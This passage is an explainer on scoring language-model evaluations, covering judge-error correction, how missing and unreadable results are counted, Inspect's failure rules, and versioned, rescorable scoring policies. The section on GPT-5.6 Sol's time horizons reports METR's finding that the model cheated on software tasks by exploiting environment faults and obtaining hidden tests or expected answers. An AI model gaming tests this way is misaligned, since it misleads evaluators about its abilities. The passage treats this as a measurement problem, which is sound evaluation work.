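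The corrected score is also much less certain than the raw one. Suppose the judge in the earlier example graded 1,000 answers, and the evaluator estimated its error rates from 200 human-labelled answers, 100 correct and 100 incorrect. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected score is 50%, plus or minus about 10 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 60%, plus or minus 3 points. Grading an unlimited number of answers would only reduce the corrected score's margin to 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set.

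If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be only 7 points. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge that's equally good at recognizing correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction saves work mainly when an evaluator can reuse one labelled set for many systems.

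### When the correction goes wrong

An evaluator can safely reuse a labelled set if the judge's two error rates stay the same, even if the share of correct answers changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share and found that the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points. The evaluator can therefore add extra failures to the labelled set, as long as they are the kind that will occur in the test.

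But judges often find one system's errors harder to spot than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, so the true result was available. Gemma was 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
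|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead and missed the true lead by 17.5 points. Correcting them with shared error rates increased the error to 37.8 points. This happened because the correction divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which measures how well the judge distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the other figures, which also makes the interval with separate rates too wide to be useful.

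PPI++ relies on the judge less when the judge is poor. It starts from the accuracy $\bar y$ that people found in a labelled sample of the system's own answers, and adjusts it by how much more often the judge accepts answers in the full test than in that sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(a_\text{test} - a_\text{sample})$$

For example, suppose people find 48% of the sample correct, and the judge accepts 58% of the sample and 60% of the full test. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the estimate is 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.492. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the method sets $\lambda$ close to 0, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. However, PPI++ needs a labelled sample from every system, and in the biology example its interval still did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

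The same problem can arise within one system's results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full benchmark and used them to correct results on easier parts of it. Of 35 corrected values, 30 came out above 100%, which is impossible, so the mistake was detectable. If the true rates had been lower, the same mistake could have produced believable numbers.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with confidence intervals, along with the difference in $J$ between any two systems being compared. A large difference is a strong reason not to correct their scores with shared error rates, but a small one doesn't make shared rates safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero with both judges. Correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to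 9 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

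## How should missing, unreadable and disputed results be counted?

Scorers and judges sometimes fail to produce a verdict, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the attempt still counts. Suppose a system attempts 100 items. It gets 60 right and 25 wrong, the scorer can't read 10 of its replies, and infrastructure errors lose the other 5. The system's accuracy depends on the denominator:

| Attempts left out | Calculation | Accuracy |
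|---|---|---|
| None | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Lost | 60/95 | 63.2% |
| Lost and unreadable | 60/85 | 70.6% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and a results table could label any of these figures "accuracy". Someone has to choose the denominator, because it is part of $g_p$, the half of the scoring policy that turns verdicts into a metric.

Leaving out an attempt amounts to guessing how it would have gone. If 60 of 85 scored attempts succeeded and another 15 are missing, dividing 60 by 85 gives the same result as assuming that the missing attempts would have succeeded at the same rate. That's reasonable if a server crashed at random, but much less so if the system tends to give unreadable replies to hard questions.

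The way unreadable replies are counted can change almost the entire score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a task from CTI-Bench in which models match software vulnerabilities to the type of weakness behind them. The scorer could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule drops unreadable replies and gives Gemma-4 100.0%, while counting them as wrong gives it 0.2%. When the auditors reran the model with a standardized pipeline, it scored 70.9%, far from either figure.

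### How Inspect records a failed attempt

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out how Inspect handles these cases. It uses "scoring policy" in a narrower sense than the one defined earlier, covering only what a scorer should record when something goes wrong and what then goes into the metric. The broader sense also includes matters such as the judge's settings and the extraction rules.

An Inspect scorer can record three outcomes:

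- A verdict on the system's work, which counts in the denominator.
- An error, if the scoring process breaks. The attempt gets no score from that scorer.
- An unscored result, if the scorer ran but couldn't reach a verdict, for example because the judge's reply contained no grade. Inspect stores a special "not a number" value, which the metrics skip.

A scorer can also return nothing if an item is outside its scope. Inspect's documentation on custom scorers gives the example of a scorer that tests code but is given an essay question. Inspect doesn't add such items to the unscored count.

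UK AISI illustrates the rules with four items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error, and one unreadable grade from the judge. Only the first two count, so accuracy is 1/2. (Inspect stops the run at the first error by default, so the evaluator has to set it to continue.) If the third item had instead failed while the system was still working on it, then with `score_on_error` enabled, Inspect would score the partial work. If the scorer marked that work incorrect, accuracy would be 1/3.

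What happens to an unreadable text depends on who wrote it. If the system under test doesn't follow the required answer format, Inspect's extraction scorers mark it incorrect. If the judge's grade is unreadable, Inspect leaves the attempt out, because a broken measuring instrument isn't evidence against the system. Scorers can store a reason code with each result:

| Reason code | Whose output failed | Meaning |
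|---|---|---|
| `invalid_response_format` | System under test | The reply doesn't follow the requested format |
| `refusal` | System under test | The system declined to answer |
| `no_response` | System under test | The reply is empty |
| `grader_failed` | Judge | The judge gave no usable verdict |
| `scoring_failed` | Scorer | The scorer couldn't provide a result |

The codes are optional, so a missing code doesn't mean scoring worked. These rules would give the system in the opening example 63.2%, because they count its 10 unreadable replies as wrong and exclude its 5 lost attempts.

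Averaging repeated attempts can hide failures. Inspect labels wrong answers and missing answers differently but gives both a value of 0. Its default averaging converts the labels to numbers before computing any metric, so wrong answers and refusals have the same effect on the metrics. Unscored attempts can also disappear from the counts. If an item has one correct attempt and one unscored attempt, the average is 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored item and no unscored ones. An evaluation in which half of all attempts had no verdict could therefore appear to have full coverage. Evaluators should count failures from the records of individual attempts, which keep the original labels and reasons.

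The same conversion can turn successes into failures. If a custom scorer returns the word "pass", which Inspect's default conversion doesn't recognize, the value becomes 0. A system that passed every item would score 0%, with no sign of missing data.

If a request to the judge fails and the scorer can't recover, Inspect can rerun the whole item, which gives the system being tested another attempt. This does no harm if the judge's failures are random, but it could favour some systems if, for example, long answers are more likely to make the judge time out. An unreadable grade doesn't trigger a rerun.

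### The case for counting malformed answers as wrong

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, takes the strictest approach by counting refusals, unreadable replies, software errors and missing results as wrong. Every model's overall score therefore has the same denominator of 12,484 items. The preprint argues that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and that a model shouldn't be able to raise its accuracy by leaving hard questions unanswered.

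Excluding unanswered items from the score rewards a system for withholding any answer that is less likely to be right than its average answer. Suppose a system gets 80% of 50 easy items right and 40% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 60%. If it stops answering half of the hard items and its accuracy on the rest stays the same, it gets 50 right out of 75 answered. Its score rises to 66.7% if the evaluator excludes the unanswered items, and falls to 50% if they count as wrong. This can happen unintentionally if the system leaves hard items unanswered more often than easy ones, which seems likely when replies run into a length limit.

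Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, shows how this can change a ranking. The preprint gave 14 models the same 294 questions twice and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. Its main score counts replies that reached the output limit as wrong. For two of the models, leaving those replies out has this effect:

| Model | Correct | Dropped for reaching the limit | Accuracy on all 294 | Accuracy without dropped questions |
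|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 3 | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 238 | 14 | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Qwen3.7 Plus ranks first with seven fewer correct answers. Excluding unreadable replies instead puts Gemini 3.7 Flash first with 244 correct answers, ahead of a model with 245. Lee doesn't claim that either lead reflects a real difference in ability, since the models were scored on different sets of questions.

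Under strict counting, a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, so a system that guesses whenever it's unsure will do at least as well as one that declines to answer. This suits an exam with no penalty for guessing, but it's a bad way to test whether a system declines when it should. Strict counting also encourages developers to train models to follow the benchmark's format, which may or may not be useful elsewhere.

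### The case for leaving them out

Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose cancer-treatment scorer appeared earlier, exclude replies that remain unreadable after repair and track them separately from clinical errors. The argument for this is that a missing bracket in a JSON reply doesn't show whether a model knows the right treatment. A hospital could also fix the bracket with better software, which wouldn't correct bad advice.

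Exclusion probably made little difference to most of their results. Replies that were cut off and became unreadable made up less than 1% of items for eight of the nine models, so counting them as wrong would lower those models' scores by less than a point. The rule could matter more for the ninth model. Excluding malformed replies is harder to defend if the hospital's software can't use them, because the patient gets no recommendation whether or not the reply is counted.

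*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also leaves out replies with no extractable answer, including refusals and empty replies. It scored 101,977 of 102,048 replies (99.9%) and publishes the percentage scored for each model and benchmark. The pooled accuracy would hardly change whether the 71 missing replies were all right or all wrong. Exclusion is much easier to accept when readers can check how much the missing replies could affect the result.

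A study sometimes needs to count unreadable replies as wrong in one measure and exclude them from another. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tests models on ordinary multiple-choice questions and on questions with no valid option, where the right response is to abstain. For ordinary accuracy, it counts a completed reply with no readable option as wrong. For the questions with no valid option, it calculates the rates of abstaining and of picking an option from readable replies only, and tracks the rest separately. This makes sense because an unreadable reply is neither an abstention nor a choice, and counting it as either would overstate that rate.

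Whether to count an unreadable reply as wrong depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the system has to deliver a usable answer, an unusable one is a failure. If the score is meant to measure knowledge rather than formatting, the evaluator should first try harder to read the reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that none of its eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test formatting. Its standardized pipeline therefore uses a language model to extract answers, and counts an unreadable reply as wrong only if that fails too. This seems a better default than excluding unreadable replies, since it avoids most of the unfairness of penalizing correct answers for their format without letting a system raise its score by not answering.

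### Whose failure is it?

A reason code records whose output failed, which may not be who caused the failure. The prompt in CyberMetric, another audited benchmark, specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder instead of replacing it, and another model, Foundation-Sec, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. Removing the placeholder restored valid replies. Inspect's codes would attribute these failures to the models, and a strict denominator would give the models very low scores (1.0% for Foundation-Sec) because of a confusing prompt.

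Evaluation code can also count infrastructure errors as model answers. SecEval, a multiple-choice benchmark, limits replies to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 for the audit required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code stored the error messages as the model's replies and took a few letters from A to D in the text as answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens. The code should have labelled the failed requests as infrastructure errors before extracting answers.

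If it had done so, the strict rule in *JMed48k* would still have given GPT-5.4 a score of zero, because that rule counts software errors as wrong answers. The argument about silence doesn't justify this, since a model can't gain by having its requests rejected. *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial reasoning, had a similar failure with five models, which scored zero on every multiple-choice question because the connecting software couldn't retrieve their answers. The preprint leaves all five out of its main tables and lists them in an appendix with the cause. That's the right treatment for a fault that affects every item, because there are no valid results from which to compute a score.

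Replies cut off by an output limit are harder to classify. ActuBench counts them among its software problems. Lee counts them as wrong but keeps them separate from unreadable replies, because the evaluator chose the limit, whereas the model made the format error. If a benchmark publishes its limit and users would face the same one, running out of tokens is arguably part of the result. If the evaluator set the limit too low for a reasoning model to finish, the cutoff is mostly the evaluator's mistake.

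Even genuine infrastructure failures may not be random. A slow system times out more often than a fast one, probably on the items that need the most work. Lee retries such failures up to three times before excluding them, and only 3 of 8,232 attempts remained without a score. Where a score is missing, the preprint gives the result both with and without that attempt in the denominator. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got 239 questions right, which is 81.6% of the 293 scored or 81.3% of all 294.

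Sometimes the question or the answer key is flawed. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, and 38 of its 7,952 results have no usable score. In 28 of these, the evaluators had given the models an outdated clause about rheumatic fever. Another six were unreadable replies, and four were timeouts or rejected requests. The benchmark also leaves five items out of its main score because they are in "equipoise", meaning they have no settled answer.

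Removing a disputed item is fair if the scorer removes it for every system. In *AusClinBench*, the scorer read an item's status from each model's own records, which differed, so one item was left out of the scores of nine models but counted for Claude Fable 5. A single item hardly matters, but the scorer should read each item's status from one central file.

In two of the unreadable replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave two JSON objects, the second correcting the first. A parser that reads the last object would have found an answer. The evaluators did not ask the models to try again, because the replies were genuine behaviour. They report that if the unreadable replies in the main test, a handful out of nearly 8,000, counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5 would drop 1.2 points to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would drop 0.6 points to 73.7%.

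### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A run can also have a readable result that the evaluator doesn't accept. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model is estimated to complete half the time.

METR calls a run cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some runs the model had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs:

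| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

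Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and puts the estimate far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them leaves no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the data put almost no upper limit on the estimate.

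Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures is the most defensible rule, because the model didn't complete the task as set. But these runs don't show whether the model could have succeeded without cheating, so the 11.3-hour time horizon may understate its ability. The figure also depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any it missed would still count as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have produced a different time horizon for the same model.

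METR still reached a conclusion about the model, but largely from other evidence. Benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions.)

METR's report is useful for scoring because it gives all three figures. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have no reason to suspect that the result depended so heavily on one scoring rule.

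### What to publish with a score

An evaluator should choose the main rule before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the denominator that favours a preferred system. Lee fixed the rules for unreadable and truncated replies before running the 14 models. The published results should then include the coverage, the number of failures by cause, and the score under the strictest and most lenient treatment. For the system in the opening example, they would look like this:

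| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 |
| Readable answers | 60 correct, 25 wrong |
| Unreadable replies | 10 |
| Lost to infrastructure errors | 5 |
| Coverage | 85% |
| Main score (lost attempts left out) | 63.2% |
| Strictest score (all 15 count as wrong) | 60.0% |
| Most lenient score (all 15 count as correct) | 75.0% |

The most lenient score isn't a serious estimate of the system's accuracy. It's there because no treatment of the 15 attempts can produce a figure outside the range from 60% to 75%. For simple accuracy, if $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct and $u$ have no accepted verdict, the range is

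$$\frac{c}{n} \;\text{ to }\; \frac{c+u}{n},$$

so its width is just the share of attempts without a verdict. That's 15 points here, less than 0.1 points for the pooled replies in the chatbot study, and 99.8 points for Gemma-4 on CTI-Bench. A time horizon has no such simple limit, because a few long tasks can move it a great deal, so the evaluator has to recalculate it under each treatment, as METR did.

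Coverage has to be reported separately for each system. In Lee's data, Claude Opus 5 scores between 83.3% and 84.4%, and Qwen3.7 Plus between 81.0% and 85.7%, depending on how replies that reached the output limit are counted. The ranges overlap, so the order of the two models depends on the counting rule, which an average over all 14 models would not have shown.

Readers can use counts by cause to apply a different rule, but they need the original replies to check whether the evaluator assigned the causes correctly. Lee's records contain each attempt's status, cost and verdict but not the model's output, so even someone with full access to them couldn't check whether a reply marked unreadable was unreadable. The published range also covers only the failures that somebody noticed. If the scorer misread a reply and marked it wrong, or METR missed a case of cheating, the attempt would be counted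 as an ordinary verdict and the range would be too narrow.

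## What does a versioned scoring policy contain, and how does it make a score repeatable?

To recompute a score, a reader needs the rule for counting lost attempts, the answer key, the extraction rules, the judge's prompt and the scoring code, all in the versions the evaluator used. A versioned scoring policy records these in one place and has an identifier that should change whenever any of them does.

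Anything belongs in the policy if changing it could alter the verdict on a stored run record or the final metric. The judge's temperature meets this test. The temperature of the system under test belongs in the run record, because changing it can't alter a reply that already exists.

| Part of the policy | How a change can move the score |
|---|---|
| Test items and ground truth | A corrected answer key reverses some verdicts, and removing an item changes the denominator |
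| Extraction and normalisation | A parser may read "2.000" as 2 or as 2000 |
| Tolerances | If the target is 50, a reply of 50.8 is right within 2% and wrong within 1% |
| Judge | A new snapshot, prompt, rubric, temperature or verdict parser can change any grade |
| Failure rules | Unreadable replies may count as wrong or drop out |
| Aggregation | Verdicts of 0, 1 and 1 give 0 if only the first attempt counts and 0.67 if all three do |
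| Code and library versions | An update can change what a scorer does without changing its name |

Tolerances are easy to get wrong because one rule rarely suits every quantity. *EMRB*, the radio-signal benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, allows an error of 10% for a bandwidth but a fixed 0.5 MHz for a centre frequency. A 1% tolerance would work badly for centre frequencies, which can lie on either side of zero. It would allow an error of 0.074 MHz for a signal at −7.41 MHz but only 0.007 MHz for one at +0.67 MHz, although there is no reason to require ten times the precision for the second signal.

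Suppose a benchmark has 200 engineering questions, of which 170 ask for a number and 30 for a short explanation. Its policy might look like this:

```yaml
policy:        bench-measurements 2.1.0
items:         items-v4.json, 200 items, sha256 9f3c...
ground_truth:  key-2026-09-14.csv, sha256 41ab...
extraction:    text after the last "Answer:", thousands commas deleted
tolerance:     |answer - target| <= 0.01 * |target|
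judge:         explanation items only
  model:       example-judge-2026-08-01
  prompt:      judge-prompt-3.txt, sha256 c07e...
  settings:    temperature 0, one vote, replies stored
  parser:      last line must be PASS or FAIL
failures:
  unreadable reply:          wrong
  no grade from the judge:   left out and counted separately
  attempt lost:              left out and counted separately
aggregation:   first attempt per item, correct / accepted verdicts
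code:          commit 7d20e1b
libraries:     requirements.lock, sha256 e58d...
```

The `sha256` values are shortened hashes of the files. The lock file lists the exact version of every software package. The judge's name includes a date because an undated name may refer to a different model next month.

### A library update that changed verdicts

Evaluators can easily overlook library versions, since a package can change while their own code stays the same. For example, UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Inspect version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, fixed two built-in scorers, `exact()` and `f1()`. Both normalise the target before comparing it with the reply, and had given a perfect score when the normalised target was empty.

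Normalisation can leave a target empty. Suppose it deletes punctuation, and a question asks which character ends a statement in a certain programming language. The target is a semicolon, so it would be deleted. If a benchmark of 200 items had four such targets, the fault could raise a system's accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. Two evaluators with identical policy files and stored replies could still get different scores because only one of them had updated Inspect.

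Three days later, version 0.3.278 changed how some of Inspect's prompt tools order a question's text and images. These tools had moved the text after the images, and they now leave it where the evaluator put it. UK AISI warns that baselines may shift on rerun, because models will see a different prompt. Rescoring an old log wouldn't show this shift, since the old replies stay the same. An evaluator therefore needs to record the library version both in the run record, for the software that ran the system, and in the policy, for the software that scored it.

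A library bug can also corrupt the logs. Before version 0.3.284, an agent that later edited a message in place could change the logged inputs and outputs of a model. Logs from those versions may differ from what the model received or wrote, and rescoring them would grade the altered text.

Inspect's version numbers give little warning of such changes. UK AISI published eleven releases between 6 and 31 October, from 0.3.277 to 0.3.287, and four of them list breaking changes. Only the last number increased each time, as it would for a minor bug fix. (The usual numbering convention permits this for software that hasn't reached version 1.0.)

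### Version numbers, hashes and signatures

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends semantic versioning for evaluations. In a version number such as 2.1.0, the first figure goes up for a significant change to the evaluation's design, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. Readers can see which version is newer and how big its author considered the change. But somebody has to remember to update the number, and the author may misjudge the effect of a change.

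With a content hash, nobody has to judge the size of a change, because software computes the hash from the policy's contents and any change gives a new value. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems with simulated attacks, identifies its scorers this way. Many of them are judges, and Microsoft measures their accuracy on human-labelled responses. The hash links each configuration to its accuracy figures. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* lists the hash's inputs: the type of scorer, the prompt templates, the grading model's name, the temperature and other generation settings, and any scorer-specific settings. A judge with a new prompt gets a new hash, so the old judge's accuracy figures don't carry over to it.

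*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that the hash covers many but not all of the settings that could affect scoring, because the software first removes the less relevant ones. This is useful because hashing every setting would give different hashes to configurations that behave identically. But someone has to decide which settings are relevant, and a wrong decision is hard to notice afterwards.

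Microsoft's list omits the grading model's provider and the scorer's code, and both omissions could matter. The list includes the model's name, but the International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It also includes the scorer's type, but if a programmer fixed a bug in how a scorer reads the judge's reply, the hash would presumably stay the same, and PyRIT would keep using accuracy figures from before the fix.

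PyRIT tracks the versions of the labelled responses and the harm definitions outside the hash. When either changes, it tests the scorer again and replaces the stored figures. Such a change is probably why Microsoft's page gives an accuracy of 84.8% in one place and 83.3% in another for what looks like the same GPT-4o judge. The exact figures correspond to 319 of 376 responses and 329 of 395, so the two tests apparently used different sets of labels. To understand the difference, a reader needs to see the version of the labelled responses next to each figure.

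A hash also doesn't show what it stands for. The same page lists two GPT-4o judges of the same type, both at temperature 0.9, with accuracies of 81.3% and 74.2%. Their prompts probably differ, but the printout omits them.

A printed signature solves this by putting the important settings in a short line beside the score. The best-known precedent is SacreBLEU, which Matt Post released in 2018 for computing BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU depends on details such as how the software splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. SacreBLEU prints these choices and its own version number with the score, so researchers can copy the whole line into a paper. A signature for the engineering benchmark could be:

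`bench-measurements 2.1.0 | key 2026-09-14 | tol 1% | judge example-judge-2026-08-01 | unreadable=wrong | first attempt | hash 8c1f`

The identifiers respond differently to the same change:

| Change | Version number | Content hash | Printed signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects the answer key | Changes if someone remembers | Changes if it covers the key | Changes if it shows the key's version |
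| Someone fixes a spelling mistake in a code comment | Usually stays the same | Changes if it covers the code | Stays the same, apart from any hash in it |
| Someone updates a scoring library | Often stays the same | Changes if it covers the installed versions | Changes if it shows the library's version |
| A provider replaces the model behind an undated name | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

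There's little reason to pick only one of them, since the sample line already contains both a version number and a hash. People can discuss "version 2.1.0", software can compare hashes, and a reader with only the published paper can see the main rules. None of them protects against the change in the last row, so the policy has to name a dated snapshot of the judge.

### A bug fix that moves three verdicts

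The sample policy has a bug. It accepts a numerical answer if the error is at most 1% of the target, but if the target is 0, then 1% of it is also 0. A reply of 0.004 is wrong, however sensible it may be. The evaluator repairs this by adding a minimum tolerance. If $a$ is the answer and $t$ the target, the rule changes from

$$|a-t| \le 0.01\,|t| \qquad\text{to}\qquad |a-t| \le \max(0.01,\; 0.01\,|t|).$$

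The new limit is never smaller than the old one, so the repair can turn wrong answers into right ones but not the reverse. Suppose the evaluator rescores one system's 200 stored replies, all of which had accepted verdicts. Three verdicts change, raising the number of correct answers from 122 to 125 and accuracy from 61.0% to 62.5%.

Under the International Network's scheme, this is a bug fix, so version 2.1.0 becomes 2.1.1. But a reader who sees that only the patch number changed would probably expect the same scores, and someone who tries to reproduce 61.0% with version 2.1.1 will fail.

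The difference may look too small to matter, since the standard error for 200 items is about 3.4 points. But that figure describes how much the score might vary with a different sample of questions. This change comes from applying two rules to the same replies, so it's exact and will appear every time. It could also reverse a ranking. If a rival had scored 62.0% under version 2.1.0 and nobody rescored it, the first system would appear to overtake it without either system having changed. (The next section covers comparisons between versions.)

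A useful convention is to rescore all the retained records after a fix and allow a patch number only if every verdict stays the same. Under that rule, this repair would become 2.2.0. Treating every fix that changes a verdict as a major version would be less useful, because most scoring fixes would then be major and the version number would no longer distinguish a repaired tolerance from a redesigned benchmark.

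Even that test isn't conclusive. If every stored system had answered exactly 0 on the three items, rescoring would show no change, and the evaluator would release the repair as a patch. The next system might answer 0.004 and get a different verdict under each version. A version number is too short to explain all this, so the evaluator has to put the explanation in a release note, which should state:

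- the old and new version numbers and hashes;
- the exact rule before and after the change, and the reason for it;
- which systems' records the evaluator rescored;
- how many verdicts changed in each direction, and on which items;
- each system's score before and after;
- which published scores the evaluator couldn't recompute, and why.

For the tolerance fix, the note might read:

> Version 2.1.1 (hash 5be2) replaces 2.1.0 (hash 8c1f). Numerical answers now have a minimum tolerance of 0.01, because the old rule rejected every non-zero answer when the target was 0. We rescored all 200 records for System A. Three verdicts changed from wrong to right (items 18, 73 and 140) and none from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.5%. We no longer have System B's replies, so its score of 62.0% is still from version 2.1.0.

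The number of verdicts changed in each direction matters because opposite changes cancel out in the accuracy score. A fix that changed eight verdicts from wrong to right and five from right to wrong would also raise the score by 1.5 points, but with thirteen changed verdicts it would deserve much closer inspection.

Much of this information should already exist, because the International Network asks evaluators who refine a protocol, including its scoring rubrics, to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A release note records the same information for changes made after publication.

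### Rescoring a stored log

Everything in that release note depends on having kept the replies. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of both the judge and the system under test. An evaluator who has the judge's replies can change the rule that extracts grades from them without running the judge again. The Network also recommends tagging each log with its purpose, such as debugging, development or the final test. Without the tags, someone may later rescore a trial run and mistake it for a final test.

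In Inspect, rescoring works as follows:

1. **Generate without scoring.** With the option `--no-score`, Inspect stores the outputs and computes no metrics. The evaluator can then develop the scorer without paying for the generation again. This step is optional, because `inspect score` also works on logs that already have scores.
2. **Check that the log is complete.** A truncated log could previously look like an empty one, but since version 0.3.286 Inspect has raised an error instead.
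3. **Run the scorer.** By default, `inspect score` applies the scorers and metrics that the original evaluation declared. The option `--scorer` selects a different scorer, and `-S` passes settings to it.
4. **Choose the output file.** Inspect creates a new file with the suffix `-scored` unless the evaluator chooses to overwrite the original.
5. **Choose what happens to the old scores.** In append mode, which is the default, the log keeps them alongside the new ones. In overwrite mode, the new scores replace them.
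6. **Compare the verdicts item by item.** This gives the counts for the release note.

Overwriting saves little and can destroy the only evidence of which verdicts changed. However, UK AISI notes that an appended scorer uses its own metrics, not those configured for the original evaluation. If the original evaluation reported pass^2 and the appended scorer reports the mean, the log contains two figures that differ in both grading and aggregation, and a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to the new grading rule. The evaluator should compare the verdicts first, then apply the same $g_p$ to both sets.

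Step 3 also depends on the software installed on the computer that does the rescoring. A log may name the scorer, but the code that runs may be newer than the code that produced the original score, so the evaluator first has to install the policy's exact code and library versions. Since version 0.3.287, `inspect score` no longer imports a scorer file just because the log names it, and it prints what it does load from the log. This should make it easier to see which parts of the policy came from the log and which the evaluator supplied.

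If a person reads a transcript and finds that a single verdict is wrong, they can correct it with Inspect's score-editing functions, which keep an audit trail. The trail should show the old value, the new value, who changed it and why. The editing tools need testing too. Until version 0.3.286, if an editor cleared a field in a score, Inspect read the edit back from the log as "unchanged".

Rescoring can also undo manual edits. If someone changes item 88 from wrong to right in the log, and a colleague later rescores the original reply, the scorer will mark it wrong again. To make the correction repeatable, the evaluator can store it in a file of exceptions that the policy applies after automatic scoring. Usually it's better to fix the rule or the answer key, since a manual edit corrects the score only for the system whose transcript someone read.

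### What nobody can rescore

A log of text is enough to rescore a quiz, but an agent's work also includes the files, databases and services that it changed. Which policy changes an evaluator can apply later depends on how much of that they saved. For the coding agent whose patch passed seven of ten tests, the requirements might be:

| Change to the policy | What the run record must contain |
|---|---|
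| Award the share of tests passed instead of requiring all ten | The result of each test |
| Ask a new judge to review the patch | The patch and any other material the judge needs |
| Add an eleventh test | The patch, the original program and the software environment for running it |
| Check for unwanted files | A snapshot of the final files |
| Check what the agent changed in an outside service | A copy of the service's state from that time |

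If the evaluator saved only the verdict of 0, they can't make even the change in the top row. If they saved the seven passes and three failures, they can switch to a score of 0.7 at once, but they can't find out how the patch would do on a new test. Even saving the patch may not be enough to run that test, because the program may need old software packages that have since disappeared. Saving an image of the whole environment avoids this problem but takes far more storage.

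Some state can't be recovered, such as a live website as it looked on the day of the test, and a snapshot contains only the parts someone thought to copy. If the state is gone, the evaluator can run the system again, provided the developer still offers that version, but a rerun can't show what verdict the old attempt would have received.

Rescoring only the attempts whose state survives could bias the score, because evaluators are most likely to delete large environments, which may belong to the hardest tasks. The honest course is to leave the old score under the old policy version and say that it can't be updated.

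### Rejecting stale scores

An identifier helps only if somebody or something checks it before scores are combined. In *EMRB*, Zhang and colleagues store a scorer version and a fingerprint of the task with every result, and software checks both. If anyone changes a question, a signal file or a scoring rule, the old scores no longer match and the software rejects them. The reporting scripts include a model's figure for a difficulty level in the table only if all 40 expected problems have results that match the current tasks and scorer.

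This is strict, but the work it creates depends on what changed. A new tolerance could make 560 results stale at one level (14 models with 40 problems each). The scorer is deterministic and calls no outside model, so the team could regrade the saved replies quickly. If a signal file changed instead, the old replies would describe a different signal, and the models would have to analyse the new one. Storing the task's fingerprint separately from the scorer's version lets an evaluator tell whether a stale result needs regrading or a new reply from the model.

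Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the scores in their own files came from different versions of the scorer. Their preprint, *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, is about routing, or choosing the language model best suited to each question. They had collected 131,328 scored replies from six models on three benchmarks, generally with many replies per question. They recomputed every score with a single script and compared it with the stored one.

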